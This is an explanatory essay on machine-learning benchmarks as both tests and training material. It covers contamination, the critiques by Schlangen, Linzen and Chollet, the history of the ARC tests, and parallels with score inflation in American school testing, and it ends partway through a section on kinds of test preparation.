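# Benchmarks as both test and training material in machine learning, and what their scores can show about capability

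## What a benchmark is and how it can serve as training material

A benchmark in machine learning is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. When a company releases a new language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), it usually publishes the model's benchmark scores, and customers, journalists and governments treat them as a measure of what the model can do. But developers often train models on the same or similar tasks, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

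The word "benchmark" has an older and simpler use in computing. *Targeting the Benchmark* (Schlangen, 2020) quotes a dictionary of computer science that describes a benchmark as a way to put a known workload on a system and measure its performance, typically to compare it with other systems. For example, an engineer who wants to compare two database servers runs the same batch of queries on both and times them. The servers are meant for other work, such as processing a bank's payments, and running the queries does not make them any better at it.

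In machine learning, a benchmark consists mainly of data. *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) defines it as one or more datasets, one or more metrics, and a way to combine the results. A metric is the rule that turns a system's answers into a number. The simplest is accuracy, the share of answers that are right.

GLUE (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) is a benchmark made up of nine English language tasks. Several of them give the system two sentences and ask whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. One pair, from a small diagnostic set that comes with the benchmark, is "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" and "I have never seen a hummingbird". The right answer is neither, since the speaker may have seen many hummingbirds, all of them flying. The largest GLUE task of this kind has about 393,000 pairs with answers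 in its training set, from which a system learns, and another 20,000 in its test set, which the organisers keep apart to score it. For some of the tasks, the organisers never published the test answers. Competitors upload their system's predictions to a website, which returns the score.

The data is split because a system could memorise all 393,000 training pairs, score 100% on them and be useless on new ones. Testing it on held-out items, which were kept out of training, shows whether it learned something that carries over. The held-out pairs are still of a familiar kind, since the system has already practised the same task on hundreds of thousands of other pairs.

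### How developers make a language model

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training means adjusting them. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text, mostly from the web. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

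The result is a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, stresses that a base model continues text rather than answering questions. Given an exam question, it may well write more exam questions.

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It includes fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the rewarded behavior more likely. For mathematics and programming, a computer program can assign the reward by checking whether the answer matches the correct one or the code passes its tests. Many benchmarks consist of such problems and checks, so developers can use the same item to test a model or to train it.

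### Three periods of testing

From about 2018 to 2020, researchers prepared a model for a benchmark by fine-tuning it on the benchmark's own training set. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known model of this period. The Google team first trained BERT to fill in masked words in 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. They then made a separate version for each GLUE task and trained it on that task's examples, which ranged from 2,500 for the smallest task they reported to 392,000 for the largest. For each task, they tried four learning rates, which set the size of the adjustments made during training, and kept the one that did best on a separate set of examples reserved for such choices. BERT scored 80.5 on the GLUE leaderboard, compared with 72.8 for OpenAI's earlier model. GLUE supplied the training examples for this purpose, and readers of the scores knew that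 models had been trained on them.

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI's own researchers then argued for dropping fine-tuning. It takes thousands of labelled examples for every new task, and a model that fits a narrow dataset closely may do badly outside it. They wrote that even a human-level score "may exaggerate actual performance on the underlying task". They instead put GPT-3's instructions in the prompt. In few-shot prompting, the tester writes out some solved examples, typically 10 to 100 in their experiments, adds an unsolved one, and lets the model continue the text, with no change to its weights.

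*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark for this way of testing. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. One question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, and offers 75, 76, 22 and 23 as answers, of which 76 is correct. The tester gives the model at most five solved questions from the same subject, then takes the letter from A to D that the model rates most probable as its answer. Random guessing would score about 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and online workers without special training scored 34.5%. The paper estimated expert accuracy at roughly 90%, partly by guesswork where exam statistics were missing.

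MMLU came with no large training set because Hendrycks and colleagues thought a model should acquire its knowledge in pretraining and the test should then measure what it had learned. This is much closer to how an examination works for a person. They pointed out that people learn law by reading and listening, and that hardly anyone could learn it from practice papers alone. Fewer than 5,000 questions from the American multistate bar exam were available anyway.

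One weakness of training on web text is that the web contains benchmarks as well as material to learn from. Brown and colleagues tried to remove everything that overlapped with their benchmarks from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some overlaps in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. They found 132 Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, in the remaining overlaps and marked the result on that benchmark with an asterisk.

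Developers now also test models as agents, which use tools such as a browser or command line to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. SWE-bench Verified tests programming in this way, and Terminal-Bench sets tasks that the agent carries out by typing commands. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent must write a four-part harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale. Hidden tests then check the work, including whether each voice stays within its range. The usual metric is the share of tasks the agent passes.

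Agent benchmark tasks are long, and there are few of them. Researchers told the journalist Stephanie Palazzolo, in *Evaluating Models is Getting Even Harder*, that current models can work on a single task for hours or days. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks, while MMLU has 14,079 test questions, so a drop of almost seven points on Terminal-Bench in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) was a difference of only six tasks. Models tested on agent benchmarks have also normally been post-trained on tasks of the same general form, whereas GPT-3 had no such training for the multiple-choice questions it was tested on.

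### Four ways a benchmark becomes training material

Anthony Cohn, in *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems*, remarks that once an evaluation's criteria are public, developers may optimise for them rather than build a more general system. Developers can end up training on a benchmark in four ways, some of which can be unintentional.

Developers can train a model on a benchmark's official training set. BERT, for example, was trained on 392,000 sentence pairs from such a set, which the rules of that period fully allowed.

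Test items, or equivalents of them, can also get into the training data, which is called contamination. This can happen by accident, when pretraining text from the web includes a page that reproduces the test. A recent case involves ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a base model from the Chinese company Baidu. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that when testers let the model continue past its answer to a problem from HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, it wrote out other problems from the same test set, none of which was in its input. Over the whole experiment, it reproduced 96% of them word for word with their reference solutions.

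A developer can avoid the test items and still make training data that resemble them. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) notes, for instance, that the developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their pretraining text to look more like question answering. If training data resemble the test items too closely, they can contaminate the test. Even a training task worded differently from a test item can be a semantic duplicate, meaning that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) therefore compares its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark items, including those in Terminal-Bench, for shared meaning as well as shared wording.

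Benchmark scores can also guide the choice of data and design. Suppose a developer trains ten small models on ten mixtures of text, tests them all on MMLU and uses the winning mixture for the large model. The large model's training then depends on MMLU's questions, even though none of them are in the training data. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, Google and Meta chose the pretraining mixtures of Gemma and Llama 3 through extensive experiments of this sort. Developers can also use benchmark scores to choose among finished models. According to Gevers and colleagues, the team behind Meta's Llama 4 submitted 27 private variants to Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, which obscured the difference between the variant that performed best there and the model the team released to the public.

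Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use the term "training on the test task" for using knowledge of a benchmark's tasks during training without using its test items. They hold that this, unlike contamination, is not malpractice. A company that wants a model to answer questions has good reason to train it on answering questions. Their view seems right as a judgement on the company's conduct, but it leaves open what the resulting score means.

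### What a score is supposed to show

Psychologists who give intelligence tests rely on the test-taker not having prepared for the specific puzzles, which benchmark users cannot take for granted. The test-taker developed whatever ability they have elsewhere, at school, at work or in daily life, and uses it for other things. In Schlangen's phrase, the test puts a standard workload on an "otherwise functioning" learner, much as the engineer does with the database server. The psychologist can therefore treat a good result on a few dozen puzzles as evidence of an ability that the puzzles only sample. Someone who had the answer sheet in advance could get the same result without that ability.

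Researchers who study animal minds cannot ask their subjects what they have seen before, so they have to be explicit about prior experience when they interpret an animal's success at a task. According to *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), they consider the animal's previous training and its familiarity with the set-up, and try to rule out other ways it could have learned the solution. Outsiders cannot do the same for most language models. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that there are no public figures for most models on how much their training data overlap with the tests, and that third parties cannot measure the overlap directly because they lack access to the data.

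Leading models now score above 90% on MMLU, the level that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for experts. Such a score shows that a model picked the right letter for nine in ten of those particular questions. It is weaker evidence that the model would do as well on new questions in the same subjects, and much weaker evidence that it could do what a person with that score can do, such as treat a patient or advise a client. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between test results and performance in practice, and attributes it to outdated tests and narrow tasks as well as contamination. A score could therefore mislead even if the model had never been trained on anything like the test.

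People disagree about benchmarks partly because they want different things from them. Sanmi Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, distinguishes guiding research from certifying that a system is ready for use, and argues that a benchmark can do the first without the second. There are three main views on what a score shows about capability, meaning what a system can do across a range of tasks, including tasks it has not met. Schlangen argues that a benchmark that also serves as training material can show how well a method learns from a dataset, but not how far a system possesses an ability. Moritz Hardt, in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, defends benchmarks as competitions whose rankings are more trustworthy than their scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies psychology's standard of construct validity, which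 requires evidence that a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

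## The argument that training on a benchmark changes what its score measures

David Schlangen, a computational linguist at the University of Potsdam, describes a cycle in his field in which one group publishes a language task with a dataset and presents it as a hard test of some ability. Other groups build models that score better, and then researchers move on to the next dataset. Schlangen asks what would have to be true for this cycle to bring machines closer to competent language use. He argues that it depends on being able to infer from a model's score on the dataset that it can do the task, and from its success at the task that it has the capability. He also argues that training on the dataset changes what a good score shows.

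### From a dataset to a capability

Schlangen defines a task as a way of getting from inputs to outputs that people can describe in words, such as "decide whether sentence A implies sentence B". A dataset is a finite collection of examples of the task, such as GLUE's sentence pairs. A capability is something that competent speakers use when they do the task, such as working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Anyone who takes a high score on a dataset as evidence of a capability assumes that the dataset represents the task well and that doing the task requires the capability.

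Schlangen uses giraffes to illustrate how a dataset D can fail to represent a task T. A dataset of giraffe photographs with accurate captions would represent the task of describing giraffes, but not the task of describing images. He also imagines a question-answering dataset in which the system judges whether statements about pictures are true. Every statement that mentions a giraffe happens to be true, and all the others are false. A model could get every answer right by checking for the word "giraffe", without using the pictures. Held-out items from the same collection would not reveal this, because they would have the same pattern.

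A milder version of this happened with the first large dataset for visual question answering, which appeared in 2015. Schlangen recounts that models without access to the images soon did competitively on it, and that other researchers built a less biased dataset in 2017. He adds that people may well still need the capability being tested, because they would not pick up the statistical patterns that a model can exploit. The same questions could therefore test the capability well in people but poorly in models.

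Even a well-made benchmark measures something different if the model has trained on it. Many language tasks look like intelligence-test items, since a person can do each of them in one quick step. But such a test assumes a learner that already functions, and a model trained on the benchmark is not one. Schlangen concludes that researchers have to ask "to what extent can algorithm A learn c from dataset D?", where c is a capability, and cannot ask to what extent a system possesses c. BERT's results on GLUE, for example, show that the training pairs contained enough information to label more pairs of the same kind, and that BERT's training method could extract it.

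To argue that a model has learned the task and not just the dataset D, researchers can collect a second dataset, D′, that represents the same task differently. For example, if online workers wrote the sentence pairs in D, linguists might take the pairs in D′ from newspapers. Schlangen would expect the same learning method to work on D′ too, but he gives more weight to whether a model trained on D does well on D′ without further training.

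Moving from the task to the capability requires a second task that seems to call for the same capability. Schlangen expects only that a similar learning method will succeed on this second task. This seems too weak on its own, since a method could learn a separate set of tricks for each task. Elsewhere in the paper he asks for more, writing that the whole practice assumes transfer, meaning that a model must be able to use what it has learned about a capability from one task in other tasks that involve it. For instance, a model that had learned to judge implication should find it easier to learn to spot where two witnesses contradict each other.

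Researchers also have to describe the capability independently of the task, because it is trivially true that a task requires the ability to do it. The claim that a task requires working out the grammar of a sentence could be false, so evidence for it is worth having. Schlangen found that his colleagues seldom spelled out such claims, and that no theory explained how language competence divides into parts that a system could learn separately. He proposed a curriculum of tasks ordered by complexity, on which researchers would study how a system develops. In an earlier version of the paper, he wrote that the tasks would then be "only measures, not targets", and in a footnote he likened the benchmark practice to a school that prepares its pupils for specific tests.

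### Tests drawn from the same source as the training data

The cognitive scientist Tal Linzen made a related criticism the same year in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (Linzen, 2020), with evidence of what models learn from a dataset. Linzen objects to the usual procedure of randomly splitting one collection into a training set and a test set, because any accidental pattern in the training set will then be in the test set too, and a model that relies on it will score well.

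His main example concerns sentence pairs that online workers wrote for researchers. A worker asked to contradict "the man is sleeping" can easily write "the man is not sleeping". The word "not" is therefore common in contradictions and rare in implied sentences. Models trained on such pairs learn to answer "contradiction" whenever the second sentence contains a negation. This is a bad rule in general, since "the man is awake" implies "the man is not sleeping".

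Linzen also cites an experiment that amounts to Schlangen's test with a second dataset. Researchers fine-tuned BERT on a large collection of sentence pairs, and it scored well on that collection's test set. They then gave it pairs constructed so that the answer depended on grammar. BERT was likely to conclude that "the detective followed the suspect" implies "the suspect followed the detective", so it had learned to do well on D without learning much of T.

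BERT could still learn more than this. When another group added training examples in which word order mattered, its judgements moved closer to people's. Linzen interprets this to mean that BERT can use grammar if the training data favour it strongly enough, and otherwise defaults to simpler rules. BERT therefore failed on the constructed pairs partly because of what the original dataset had rewarded.

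Linzen also objects that leaderboards don't account for how much text a model was trained on. Google's T5 scored 88.9% on SuperGLUE, a successor to GLUE. This was more than 20 points above BERT's score from a few months earlier and close to the 89.8% scored by people without training. T5 and BERT had similar designs, but Linzen estimates that T5 was trained on about 130 billion words, some 40 times as many as BERT, and that a person encounters fewer than 100 million before adulthood. He also calls the comparison with people arguably unfair, since the models had been trained on hundreds of thousands of examples from the same source, while the people had to rely on their general knowledge of the language.

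Linzen proposes keeping existing leaderboards and adding one that uses benchmarks only for testing. He doubts that anyone can build a dataset free of accidental patterns, so he would keep models from training on the benchmark. Experts would write test items that are hard to solve by shortcuts. Developers would teach a model the form of the task with separate data and as few examples as possible, and models would train on standard collections of text, some smaller than 100 million words.

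### Skill that developers can buy

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, extended the criticism from language to intelligence in general. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) uses chess as a warning. In the 1970s, many researchers thought that playing chess well would require planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, because it does in people. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and its makers had learned how to build a chess program but little about human thought.

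Chess skill is good evidence of intelligence in a person because nobody is born knowing how to play, so a strong player must have learned through a general ability that is also useful for other tasks. This inference doesn't hold for a machine that acquired its skill in another way. Chollet writes that developers can "buy" skill by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying enough practice, and that neither necessarily makes the system better at handling something new.

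His limiting case is a lookup table that stores situations from a game, each with the right move. For a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and returns its move. If developers can generate unlimited examples, such a table can master any video game without any gain in its ability to generalise. OpenAI Five, which played a restricted version of the video game Dota 2 with 16 of more than 100 characters, had a similar weakness. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but within days of its release to the public, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

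Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill over a range of tasks. The measure takes account of what the system knew beforehand, how much relevant practice it had and how far the test departs from the practice. To make this exact, he treats a solution to a task as a computer program. H(S) is the length of the shortest program, S, that reaches the required level of skill in the test. H(S | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces S with the help of some information X. The difference between them is what X contributes. He then defines the following quantities, each divided by H(S):

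- Priors, P: how much of the solution the system's initial state supplies.
- Experience, E: how much new and relevant information the system receives during practice, added up step by step.
- Generalisation difficulty, G: how much of the solution is still missing, given the initial system and the simplest program that does as well as possible in practice.

Leaving aside the differences between possible courses of training, which Chollet weights by their probability, each task contributes

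value of the task × skill × G / (P + E)

and the system's intelligence is the average over all tasks in the chosen range.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortest solution takes 1,000 bits. A system starts with 200 of them and gains another 300 from practice, so P is 0.2 and E is 0.3. The other 500 are missing, so G is 0.5, but the system still reaches the required skill. Its fraction is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3), or 1. A second system starts with the same knowledge and reaches the same skill, but it gains 700 bits from practice, which leaves 100 missing. Its fraction is 0.1 / (0.2 + 0.7), or about 0.11. If practice covers the whole test, G is zero and the task adds nothing to the system's intelligence, however high its score.

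No program can find the shortest program for every problem, so nobody can calculate this measure exactly, but in practice it can guide the design of tests. Chollet wants a test to assume only knowledge that people have from birth or very early childhood, such as a sense of objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry. The test should not depend on language or on anything a test-taker might have practised.

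Chollet does not present this as the only valid definition. He concedes that when someone wants a system for only one fixed task, performance on that task is the right measure. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skill, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it.

### What happened to the ARC tests

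Chollet built his own benchmark along these lines, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a single rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so in principle nobody can prepare for any of them. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

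François Chollet's ARC benchmark came with 400 public training puzzles to show systems the format and the basic concepts. Its official scores came from private puzzles, and progress on these was slow at first. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best competition entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on the examples in each puzzle before it answers. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the competitions, released the harder ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. That year's winner scored 24% on it, using test-time training and many artificially generated puzzles.

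The foundation then found a sign that a leading commercial model had trained on ARC material. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a check of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in which the prompt gave the grids as arrays of numbers and did not mention ARC or any colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers. Chollet and colleagues took this as strong evidence that ARC data were well represented in the model. They could not tell whether this was accidental or deliberate, or how much it had raised the score. The model had not necessarily seen private puzzles, since it could have learned the colours from the public ones.

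Developers can prepare a model for the private puzzles without seeing them. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a simple method. A model invents new puzzles in the ARC style and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the model trains on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Repeating this over millions of puzzles could cover the possible rules so densely that few puzzles in the private set would be unfamiliar. The method resembles Chollet's lookup table, with practised reasoning in place of stored moves. The foundation believes that models beat ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 through this kind of preparation, whether or not anyone intended it. But it also credits the models with some real ability to adapt, because training on merely similar puzzles would have helped them less without it.

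ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. It has 25 public games and 110 private ones. The designers deliberately made the private games harder and unlike the public ones. To check that two games were different enough, they asked whether a single program less than half as long as two separate solutions combined could solve both. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game stayed in the benchmark only if at least two of them finished it.

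The score depends on how many actions a player needs. A system that takes 100 actions on a level where the human baseline is 10 gets (10/100)², or 1%, for that level. At release, the best of the leading models scored 0.5% overall.

The foundation also tried to stop developers from preparing systems for the games. For its official leaderboard, it decided to give all models the same brief, general prompt and no special harness. A harness is software that surrounds a model and, for example, stores its notes or suggests a strategy. Researchers built harnesses using three of the public games and then tested them on the rest. On a variant of one game, a harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without it.

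Scores still depended heavily on the set-up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 did far better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. With these settings, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. A benchmark score can therefore understate a model's capability as well as overstate it.

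*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up, where it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With an adapter that preserves its reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9%. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. According to ARC Prize, the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them. The table combines early results with those of OpenAI's GPT-6.2, which come from ARC Prize's November 2026 list and, for the standard set-up, from Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

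| Test | Released | Early result | GPT-6.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20% (2020 competition winner) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (2025 competition winner) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (best leading model at release) | 100% with adapter, 70.3% with standard set-up |

Smaller systems improved too. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in the 2026 competition, and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. The foundation is planning ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

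In Chollet's terms, ARC-AGI-3 measures one part of experience well and omits another. The action count shows how much practice a system needs within a game, but not how many other games appeared in its training. The foundation relies on the private games being novel enough to make that earlier training less useful. GPT-6 Astra's result is good evidence that it can quickly learn unfamiliar games of this general type, but does not show how far the ability extends. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that Chollet's approach risks measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

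### A learned capability is still a capability

Schlangen's argument shows that training a system on a benchmark changes what its score measures, but it does not show that the system lacks the capability. Someone who learned to swim to pass a swimming test can still swim. Their test result does not show whether they could swim in the sea, but neither would the result of someone who had learned for pleasure in the same pool.

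Training on a benchmark removes one reason to believe that a system has the capability being tested, which is that it could hardly have done well otherwise. Other evidence can take its place. BERT failed when researchers tried it on sentence pairs in which grammar mattered, so its high test score was misleading. Had it passed, its training on the benchmark's own examples would have been no reason to dismiss the result. Experiments on how often training carries over to similar tasks have had mixed results.

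Chollet's standard is stricter than Schlangen's. A system could pass Schlangen's tests by doing well on new datasets and related tasks, yet count as unintelligent on Chollet's definition because it needed enormous amounts of practice. The amount of practice matters less for judging what a system can do now than for predicting what it will be able to do next. A hospital that needs patient leaflets translated has no reason to mind that the system was trained on a trillion words. But a system that learned one skill from a vast supply of examples may need another vast supply for the next skill, and for some tasks nobody has one. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy on ARC differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand, a difference that accuracy alone would not show.

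### Models that nobody fine-tuned on the benchmark

When Schlangen wrote, most models tested this way were separate copies that each served only one task, like BERT's versions for GLUE. People use today's general models for correspondence, programming and much else, so these models look more like the "otherwise functioning" learner of an intelligence test. GPT-3's few-shot prompting and MMLU also met much of Linzen's demand in the year he made it. If the argument applied only to official training sets, it would now be mostly of historical interest.

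The argument applies to more than training on a benchmark's own items, because any preparation for the test weakens the inference from score to capability. Gemini 3 recognised ARC's format without being told about it. A developer who generates a million problems in the style of a benchmark has made a training set for it, even if the benchmark was published without one. Preparation now varies in degree. A general model may have seen a test's exact items, thousands of close imitations, or only ordinary text on the same subject, and the inference is weaker the closer that material is to the test.

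The newer scores are harder to interpret than BERT's in one respect. Schlangen asked what an algorithm can learn from a dataset, and BERT's score clearly showed this because the dataset was known. Outsiders rarely know what a current model was trained on, so they can't treat its score as a measure of how well it performs without preparation or of what it learned from a known dataset.

General models make Schlangen's other tests easier to run, because anyone can give the same model a second dataset or a related task without retraining it. This was seldom possible with a copy of BERT built for one purpose. But it is hard to find a second dataset that is really new to a model trained on much of the web and on many kinds of generated problems. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues still held that the reasoning of such models was tied to the knowledge in their training, and that machines able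 to adapt efficiently enough for paradigm-shifting innovation were science fiction. By December, according to Faisal, the ARC Prize team was citing an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a product of the same abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests. The two assessments are compatible if a model can combine what it has learned in ways that nobody had before. Such a model's benchmark score can reflect both extensive training and a real capability to solve new problems, and the score alone cannot show how much each contributed.

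## Teaching to the test in schools and practice on intelligence tests

Schlangen compared training models on benchmarks to a school preparing its pupils for specific tests. Education researchers have studied such schools for decades. They can estimate how much the preparation inflated scores by giving the pupils a different test of the same subject. Psychologists have measured how much people's scores rise when they retake an intelligence test.

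### A test as a sample

Most tests cover a tiny part of what the tester wants to measure. In *Measuring Up* (2008), the education researcher Daniel Koretz describes achievement tests as small samples of behaviour that people use to estimate mastery of a very large domain, such as eighth-grade mathematics. He illustrates this with a 40-word vocabulary test.

Suppose a teacher wants to know how many of 10,000 common words a pupil can spell, and the true number is 6,000. The teacher picks 40 of the words at random and reads them out. The pupil will get about 24 right, or 60%, and usually between 18 and 30. The score is a fair estimate for the other 9,960 words because the pupil's studies had nothing to do with which 40 the teacher picked.

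If the pupil gets the list the night before and learns the 16 words they didn't know, they will score 40 out of 40. That score suggests they can spell nearly all 10,000 words, but they can spell only 6,016. A classmate who can spell 9,000 words but never saw the list will get about 36 and look like the weaker speller. The table compares learning the list with ordinary spelling lessons that teach the pupil 1,500 more words.

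| Preparation | Words the pupil can spell | Likely score on the test | Likely score on 40 new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 24 | 24 |
| Learning the test list | 6,016 | 40 | 24 |
| Ordinary spelling lessons | 7,500 | 30 | 30 |

Learning the list raises the pupil's score by 40 percentage points but their spelling by only 0.16 points. Koretz calls this score inflation, which means that scores rise more than proficiency in the domain. The 40 words were a good sample before someone taught them to the pupil, and Koretz stresses that score inflation can occur even when the test has no flaw.

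### A district that changed its test

In the late 1980s, many American states and districts reported rising scores after attaching consequences to tests. In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) checked whether pupils scored as well on other tests. They studied third-grade pupils in a large, poor urban district, which they left unnamed. The district had used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986 and then switched to a similar one. In 1990, the researchers gave the old test to 840 pupils in 36 schools.

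The scores are grade equivalents, in which 3.7 means the level of an average pupil in the seventh month of third grade. In mathematics, the median school scored 4.25 on the old test in 1986. In 1987, on the new test, the median fell to 3.7, partly because the publisher had compared pupils with a more recent and stronger national group. By 1990 the median had risen to 4.3 on the new test, but it was only 3.83 on the old one, about four months of schooling below the 1986 level. From the new test's scores alone, the public could reasonably have concluded that the schools had returned to their 1986 level.

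About 750 pupils took both tests in 1990, which allows a more direct comparison. In mathematics, the median pupil was at the 67th percentile nationally on the district's new test and at the 51st on the old one, after an adjustment to make the national groups comparable. Teachers had apparently prepared the class of 1990 for the new test, as teachers had prepared the class of 1986 for the old one.

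The pupils might have made less effort on a test that didn't count. To check this, the researchers gave another group a parallel form of the current test, with different questions of the same kind. That group's results were within two percentile points of its official results, so lack of effort probably does not explain the gap. This also suggests that pupils had not just memorised particular questions, although the two sittings were only weeks apart and practice could have hidden a small loss.

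Another group took a test that the researchers had written to cover the same content in other formats, including open-ended questions. The researchers also gave this test in two other districts so that they could adjust for its harder format. After this adjustment, pupils scored 15 percentile points lower in mathematics than on the official test, and 7 points lower in reading.

The results were less consistent outside mathematics. In vocabulary, the median pupil fell from the 48th percentile on the current test to the 35th on the old one, but in reading the drop was only from the 42nd to the 38th. Changes in the district's population do not explain the overall decline, since the share of minority pupils in the schools had hardly changed on average.

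The essay *Source of Lake Wobegon* disputes the link between high stakes and score inflation, and blames lax test security instead. It objects that much of the case for the link rests on this one study, which identifies neither the district nor the tests. That secrecy is a weakness, because nobody else can check the results. But if leaked questions had been the main cause of inflation in this district, pupils should have done clearly worse on the parallel form, and they didn't.

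### Kentucky and Texas

Later studies compared statewide test results with results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that has no consequences for pupils or teachers. NAEP is hard to teach to, partly because each pupil answers only a sample of a large pool of questions.

Kentucky introduced its own test, KIRIS, in the early 1990s. It was meant to cover similar skills to NAEP, so scores on the two tests should have moved roughly together. But Koretz told Education Week (2008) that fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on KIRIS between 1992 and 1994 while slipping slightly on NAEP. Koretz and Barron's RAND report, *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998), examines how much of the state's large gains was real.

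Kentucky's NAEP reading score later rose, from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998. But the share of the state's sample left out of the calculation also grew, from 3.9% to 8.9%, according to an analysis published by NCES, the federal statistics agency responsible for NAEP. These pupils had disabilities or limited English, so excluding them could have raised the average. Kentucky's pupils may still have learned something from the reforms during the two years of flat NAEP scores, but the sharp rise on KIRIS was a poor guide to how much their reading had improved by 1994.

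The figures for Texas are more detailed. Pupils in Texas had to pass the state test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS), to graduate from high school, and their scores affected the appraisals of their teachers and principals. The state published the questions each year and wrote very similar ones for the next year. In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared gains on the two tests in standard deviations, which measure how widely pupils' scores are spread.

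Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on TAAS rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the ethnic group. Gains of that size would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to between the 62nd and 69th. On NAEP, the gains were 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for others, which would move the same pupil to about the 55th or 56th. TAAS scores also showed black and Hispanic pupils catching up with white pupils, but NAEP scores did not.

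But some of the improvement was real. Fourth-grade mathematics scores in Texas rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations on NAEP between 1992 and 1996, substantially more than in the country as a whole. The gains on TAAS were much larger.

Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* replies that pupils naturally improve more on a test that follows their state's curriculum than on a general one. This is a fair objection if people take the score to mean only that pupils learned what Texas chose to teach. It is weaker if parents and employers take the score to mean that children read better, because a large gain in reading should also show up on NAEP, which is a broad reading test.

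The same thing happened nationally after the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 made American schools answerable for test results. A National Academies panel reviewed the evidence and found that gains shrank to about 0.08 standard deviations on outside tests such as NAEP (Education Week, 2011). A gain of that size would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

### Which preparation helps pupils learn

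Some ways of preparing pupils for a test are just good teaching. Koretz distinguishes seven kinds of preparation. He expects working more effectively, teaching more and working harder to produce real learning, unless schools take them to excess. Cheating produces no real learning. Reallocation, alignment and coaching can produce real learning, inflated scores or both.

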